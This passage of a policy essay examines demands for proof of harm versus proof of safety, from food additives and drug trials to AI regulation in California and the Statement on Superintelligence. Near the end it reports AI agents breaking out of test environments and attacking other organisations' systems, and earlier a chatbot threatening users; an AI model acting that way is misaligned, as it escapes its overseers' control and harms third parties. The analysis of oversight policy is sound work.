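Hansen and Tickner barely consider lost benefits in their count. They ask whether a danger existed, while Sunstein worries that a measure against a real danger may do more harm than good. They list DDT as a real risk, but that doesn't show whether giving it up led to more deaths from malaria. On nuclear power, they answer the critics by pointing to accidents, waste and high construction costs, without weighing these against the damage from burning more fossil fuel. They also suggest that over-regulation "can be quickly caught", but by their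 own account the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved no further uses of food irradiation from the late 1960s until the early 1980s.

In one of their cases, regulators handled the trade-off well. Nitrites in cured meat prevent botulism but can form carcinogens. In 1978, American officials required lower nitrite levels and an additive that blocks the harmful reaction, rather than banning nitrites. Residual nitrite eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level, and the meat was still protected against botulism.

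### The cost of caution in Japan and in drug trials

After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel, which raised the price of electricity. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that people used less heating as a result, and that at least 1,280 more died in cold weather between 2011 and 2014. Their data covered 21 cities with 28% of the population, so the national figure would be higher. They pointed out that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident. However, a government deciding whether to restart reactors should compare these deaths with those that a future accident might cause, rather than with those from an accident that has already happened. The number of future deaths is much harder to estimate, though it would have to be large for the shutdown to have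 saved lives.

Drug approval allows a more systematic test, because the law already makes companies show that a drug works before they sell it. Here a false positive means approving a useless drug, and a false negative means rejecting a good one. The usual limit on false positives is 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the limit that would minimise expected harm to patients. For pancreatic cancer, it was 23.9–27.8%, about ten times the usual limit. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2–1.5%, so the usual limit is too lax.

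Montazerhodjat and Lo's 2015 working paper of the same name explains the method. They estimated the harm from each kind of error using American data on the burden of each disease, counting patients who receive an ineffective treatment during the trial as well as those affected afterwards. They then assigned prior probabilities to whether the drug works, and searched for the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm. A patient with advanced pancreatic cancer has far more to lose from the rejection of a good drug than from the approval of a useless one. The calculation assumes that useless drugs have side effects, which favours a stricter threshold. It also assumes that the threshold doesn't affect the quality of the drugs companies submit, which favours a looser one, since an easier test might encourage companies to submit worse drugs. Even with those reservations, a single threshold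 for every disease is hard to defend.

### Three substitutes for certainty

*Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)* suggests three ways for an agency to proceed without proof. The simplest is to collect more data when that can be done quickly, and few people would object to this.

They also proposed triaging questions by whether the available studies had enough statistical power to answer them. An agency would then stop treating an underpowered study's failure to find harm as reassurance. But a study's power depends on the size of the effect. In the town with one expected cancer case, the study that usually misses a doubling of the risk would detect a tenfold increase about 99% of the time. So someone has to decide how large an increase matters before the triage can begin.

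If a dispute remains unresolved, the sociologists think the agency should guard against the error that the evidence rules out with less confidence. In their example, the evidence rules out one error with 78% confidence and the other with only 43%, so the agency should worry more about the second.

The two confidence figures in the sociologists' rule are not on the same scale. Confidence against a false positive is calculated by assuming there is no harm, and confidence against a false negative by assuming a harm of a chosen size. Neither is the probability that the harm is real. Suppose a test gives a false alarm 22% of the time when a product is safe and detects a real harm 43% of the time. If the harm had a 50% chance of being real beforehand, a positive result raises that to about 66%. If it had a 2% chance, the same result raises it to only about 4%. The rule leads to the same decision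 in both cases. It also ignores how severe the harm would be, so it would treat a possible skin rash the same as a possible fatal cancer.

Bayesian statistics supplies the missing probability by combining the new data with a prior estimate based on earlier evidence. The statistician Frank Harrell, in Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026), phrases the question as "given the data, what's the chance the treatment works?" The FDA accepted such methods for medical devices in 2010, and in January 2026 it published draft guidance on using them as the main analysis in drug trials. According to the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach in the draft keeps part of the old standard by calibrating a trial to its false positive rate.

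### Comparing expected costs

Once there is a probability to work with, an agency can compare the expected cost of acting with the expected cost of not acting. Let p be the probability that the harm is real, H its size, s the share of it that a measure would avert, and C the cost of the measure. Without the measure, the expected loss is pH. With it, the expected loss is C + p(1 − s)H. The measure is worth taking when

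p > C ÷ (H × s)

A $10 million measure that would avert 80% of a $500 million harm is worth taking if the probability of harm is above 2.5%, which may be no more than a reasonable suspicion. If the harm would be only $20 million, the same measure is worth taking only if the probability is above 62.5%. The standard of proof therefore depends on what is at stake, and neither "prove it is dangerous" nor "prove it is safe" is a sensible general demand.

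Cheaper measures need less evidence. A $1 million monitoring programme that would avert a fifth of the $500 million harm is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above 1%. Sunstein similarly suggests that weak evidence might justify further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls.

The rule also avoids the paralysis Sunstein describes, provided that C includes any new dangers the measure creates. Similarly, according to a National Academies discussion, the value of cautious risk estimates depends on being able to remove a hazard without creating significant new risks.

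The calculation doesn't remove the disagreements over values that Sarewitz described. Somebody still has to put a price on a life, and the calculation ignores who pays, although the cost may fall on a company and the harm on its neighbours. The inputs can also be very uncertain. The stricter arsenic limit would have cost a little over $200 million a year and saved between five and 112 lives, so each life saved would have cost anywhere from less than $2 million to about $40 million. A regulator using the rule would at least have to state which figure it believed.

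### When to wait for a study

Sometimes the best choice is to wait, even though acting now would be better than never acting. Suppose the $500 million harm has a 5% probability. The $10 million measure could avert $400 million of that harm, an expected benefit of $20 million, so taking it at once has an expected net benefit of $10 million. Suppose also that a $1 million study could determine within a year whether the harm is real, and that if it is, the delay would reduce the avertable part by $40 million. Waiting then has an expected net benefit of $16.5 million, which is higher because the agency would probably find that it didn't need the measure.

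Waiting is no longer worthwhile if the delay would make more than $170 million of the avertable harm unavoidable. Waiting is also a mistake if the harm is already likely. If the probability of harm is 50%, acting at once is worth $190 million and waiting is worth $174 million. These figures assume the study always gives the right answer. A study as weak as the small-town one would rarely justify a delay.

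The 1976 swine flu campaign shows how difficult the choice can be. In January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly flu of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost $7 billion. If vaccination could have averted half of a similar loss, the programme was worth its price at any probability of a pandemic above about 4%, so the decision was defensible.

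But one member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. The committee never properly discussed this, although some officials thought distribution would take too long. Their concern was reasonable, because in 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached patients before the main outbreaks. Forty million people received the vaccine, but the pandemic never came. By mid-December, doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, including six deaths, and the rate was higher among the vaccinated. The government suspended the programme.

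### Harms of almost unlimited size

The expected-cost rule gives strange results when someone claims that a harm would be nearly infinite. If the possible loss is $100 trillion, the $10 million measure that averts 80% of it is worth taking at any probability above one in eight million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster so precisely. As the claimed harm grows, the required probability approaches zero. The rule then begins to resemble the position of a European conference on the seas, which Sunstein quotes as declaring that if the worst case is serious enough, "even a small amount of doubt" about safety should stop an activity.

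Opponents of the measure can use the same argument. They need only describe a catastrophe that the measure might cause, or one that the banned technology might have prevented, and the arithmetic will justify doing the opposite. This leads back to the paralysis Sunstein described, because the arithmetic can now justify either choice.

Ignoring every remote catastrophe would be a poor solution. Even Sunstein thinks that a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention. It is better to require some evidence that a threat is real before multiplying its probability by its harm, as the New South Wales court did with the mobile-phone mast, and to examine the catastrophes on both sides equally hard. But wherever a government sets the threshold for evidence, it may dismiss a real disaster whose early evidence falls just short.

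## Demands for proof in the debate over AI regulation

The largest harms that people fear from AI have never happened, so both sides of the regulation debate can demand evidence that nobody has. In 2024, opponents of a California AI safety bill asked for proof of harm, and a year later campaigners asked for proof of safety before anyone builds an AI that outperforms people at nearly everything.

### Proof of harm

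SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans before training them and to be able to shut them down. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom with several colleagues to oppose it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes them as finding "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause harms such as mass casualties. Newsom vetoed the bill that September, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

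Neither text is quite a SCAM. Lofgren's group accepted that the risks might justify precaution and said that "current evidence suggests otherwise", a judgement that new evidence could change. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main complaint was that the bill selected models by size and cost, so it would miss smaller ones that might be just as dangerous. But neither Lofgren nor Newsom said how much evidence would be enough.

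Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". Marginal risk is the risk a new technology adds to what existing technology already makes possible. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only information that a search engine would also provide, it poses no marginal risk, and restricting it makes no one safer.

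The comparison is sensible, but for rare disasters it can be almost impossible to measure directly. Suppose terrorists would carry out one successful biological attack per century without AI, and AI doubles that rate. Detecting the doubling with 80% power would take about ten expected cases at the old rate, or a thousand years of records, by the same arithmetic as in the small-town cancer study. Researchers therefore have to test something else, such as whether novices with a chatbot get further in a laboratory task than novices with a search engine, in a trial that might take weeks. Somebody must then judge how much a better laboratory score raises the risk of an attack, and "once we understand" doesn't specify what result would be enough.

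The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can estimate the largest risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they call such estimates meaningless because there is no past data to calibrate them, and they argue against basing policy on them. If they are right, the expected-cost rule can't be applied, because it requires a probability. But a government that does nothing for this reason is still making a choice, which makes sense only if the risk is fairly low or the available measures are poor.

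### Who produces the evidence

Casper and his co-authors reply that the existing evidence is skewed, so a policy that relies on it will neglect certain risks. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft launched its Bing chatbot in February 2023, the chatbot sometimes threatened users, but Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Companies also carry out or fund much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most of the academic computer scientists whom Abdalla and Abdalla studied in 2020 had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them.

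There is no record of an unprecedented harm before it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues say these successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings. They should have reassured the engineers very little, because by the formula for ruling out a risk, nine straight successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of failure as high as 28% on each flight.

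AI companies don't always hide danger. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported that, by their own assessments, newer models increased the risk of biological weapons. A company might even exaggerate a risk if it expects the resulting rules to hurt its rivals more than itself. The better complaint is that outsiders can't check what companies choose to publish, whether it understates or overstates the risk.

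*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also compares the AI debate with the tobacco and climate campaigns. It asks readers to guess the sources of three anonymous warnings against acting too soon, which are hard to tell apart. One came from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from the physicist Fred Singer's 1990 paper against climate action, and the third from Lofgren's letter.

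Despite the similar wording, the evidence was different. By 1965 large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, whereas in 2024 nobody had recorded a mass-casualty event caused by an AI model. The tobacco and oil companies also had private research that contradicted their public doubts. Casper and colleagues do not show that Lofgren or Newsom had such research, and they warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as one group.

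They make a more direct charge against *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. The article argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. Five of its authors had undisclosed company ties. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded firms such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say which.

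Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't make the argument wrong, for the reason de Melo-Martín and Intemann gave about scientists on company payrolls. The standard in the 2024 article also applied only to policies that commit a government heavily, so policies that require less commitment wouldn't have to meet it.

### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how developers work by requiring them to register, test, document and report. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. They argue that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but that it is a reason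 to adopt process regulation at once, because process rules help produce the missing evidence.

They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most powerful models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one.

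The expected-cost rule supports process rules, since most impose little burden. A registration rule applied to the wrong companies makes them fill in unnecessary forms, while a ban on the wrong product deprives people of it. Some process rules are more burdensome, however. Requiring an outside assessment before every release could delay a useful model for months, and the expense would be harder for a small firm to absorb than for a large one.

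A duty to document dangers also changes what companies have an incentive to record. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that opposing lawyers can use internal memos on design hazards against them in court. A company that heeds this warning will have little evidence to show a regulator.

Bommasani's side has moved towards the same position. In July 2025 he and 19 co-authors acknowledged that people have used "evidence-based policy" to justify inaction, and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. The group included all five people whose company ties had drawn the complaint, and several of them disclosed business interests this time. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require large companies to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers from legal action. Most of these recommendations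 would fit into the list of 15.

The remaining disagreements are narrower. Casper and colleagues defend training cost and computing power as provisional triggers for process rules, whereas Bommasani's group warns against relying entirely on them and gives more weight to marginal risk. Neither group specifies what evidence would justify a substantive rule, but Bommasani's group suggests agreeing in advance on how to respond to particular findings. People could agree on a response to a dangerous finding even if they disagree about whether one will ever appear.

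Legislators have so far mostly chosen process rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

### Proof of safety

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, makes the opposite demand. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers.

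Others want developers to bear the burden of proof for less extreme systems. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists gaps in regulation, including safety evidence before release and stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

The strongest reason to demand that developers prove their systems safe is that some mistakes can't be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them and the company can't recall them. If a superintelligent system escaped human control, people might have no chance to correct the mistake, whereas governments could later lift a ban that proved unnecessary. As with other products, putting the burden of proof on developers would also give them a reason to look for faults.

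The Statement's standard is vague, however, because it doesn't specify which scientists count or what share of them must agree. Climate scientists reached their consensus by studying a planet that was already warming, but nobody can observe a superintelligence before somebody builds one. Waiting would also do harm if such a system could have found treatments for diseases that kill people in the meantime. Claims that either building or delaying superintelligence would do enormous harm raise the problem of near-infinite harms again.

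prof serious (2026), in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, raises a more practical objection. The pseudonymous writer is a chartered engineer who accepts codes, standards and criminal penalties as a normal part of engineering, but fears that rules based on speculative harms will restrict the experiments needed to understand them. Then "uncertainty justifies restrictions, and the restrictions act to preserve the uncertainty". The essay adds that early rules can shape a technology's design in ways that outlast the rules themselves, and that they may protect established companies from competitors.

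How far this applies to the Statement depends on whether experiments with weaker systems reveal how a superintelligence would behave. If they do, scientists can keep learning during a ban, because the Statement doesn't forbid work on weaker AI. Otherwise, the only way to find out may be to build one, which the signatories consider too dangerous. The ban would then block the evidence needed to lift it.

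The essay proposes an observatory with access to company data and reports of incidents and near misses, and a direct route to bodies that could quickly order changes or restrict a use. Those bodies could act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone was hurt. This proposal is much closer to the position of Casper and colleagues than to a SCAM. It would work well for harms that build up gradually, but less well for a harm that arrives without a near miss.

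### California changes course

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting while harm may occur. The term comes from the scientific reviews led by Bengio, the latest of which is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may leave society unprepared, and a sudden jump in capabilities could make prevention impossible.

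California has tried to resolve the dilemma by producing evidence. After the veto, experts convened by Newsom wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and legislators drew on it for a new law, SB 53. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes how the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and lets government bodies check their claims. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened the bill before Newsom signed it in September 2025.

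A year later, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organisations' systems. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, describes how public alarm over these incidents led Newsom to revive parts of the bill he had vetoed. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) of 18 September also cited apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and hacking that sometimes went undetected for months. He gave state agencies until 16 November to advise on four changes:

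- placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large developers
- having outsiders verify companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models
- making companies report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a system

The resulting report, 85 pages long, had four expert advisers, including Alondra Nelson, one of Bommasani's co-authors in 2025. It went further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill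 Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), developers would also have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

The report also proposes a power to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, but only once doing so creates a material risk of catastrophe. AI Special Session objects in *Newsom: call a special session on AI safety* that by the time the danger is clear it may be too late, and wants the cap immediately. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. The package legislators introduced on 7 December includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026).

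Newsom's 2026 order was partly a response to evidence he had asked for in 2024, which counts against calling his veto a SCAM. But the order cites hacks and apparent attempts at weapons, whereas Lofgren's letter had said there was little evidence of mass casualties, so Newsom acted on a lower standard of proof than the letter implied. Politics probably mattered as well, since Kuang describes him as a likely presidential contender.

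The delay did reduce outside scrutiny. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, while Newsom's order gives the state until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for independent verifiers. Newsom also asked for a definition of reportable incidents that covers the recent ones, which suggests that SB 53 didn't clearly cover them.

Whether SB 1047 would have prevented any of the attacks is much less certain. A kill switch doesn't help against an agent nobody has noticed, and auditors might or might not have spotted the weak test environments. Legislators also learned something by waiting about which rules they needed, such as faster incident reports. But they learned much of it from accidents that harmed other organisations, which is a poor substitute for the study that can make waiting worthwhile.

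### One demand from each side

The four questions for telling a fair request for proof from a SCAM work for demands in either direction, if "harm from delay" includes the benefits people lose while they wait. Here they are applied to Casado's demand and the Statement on Superintelligence.

| Question | Understand marginal risk before making new rules | Reach consensus on safety before building superintelligence |
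|---|---|---|
| Is the standard stated and reachable? | Partly: trials can measure some marginal risks, but no result counts as enough | Hardly: there is no definition of consensus and no superintelligence to test |
| Does the person demanding evidence support gathering it? | Doubtful: Casado's firm opposed SB 1047, whose audits and incident reports would have supplied some | Mostly: research on weaker systems could continue |
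| Does the same standard apply to the opposite claim? | No: existing rules stay in force without proof that they are adequate | No: the ban starts without a consensus that development is unsafe |
| Does the demand allow for the cost of delay? | No: it leaves out harm that occurs before the risk is understood | Barely: the Statement mentions AI's benefits but doesn't weigh the loss of them |

Both demands are flawed, but Casado's would be easier to fix, because researchers could name in advance the trial result that should lead to new rules. The Statement's supporters can't name such a result for superintelligence itself, but they could name tests that a developer must pass before building each more capable system. Passing them would not prove that the next system was safe, so signatories who want near-certainty would probably reject this compromise. They would then have to explain why they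 prefer a standard nobody can meet to openly calling for a permanent ban.
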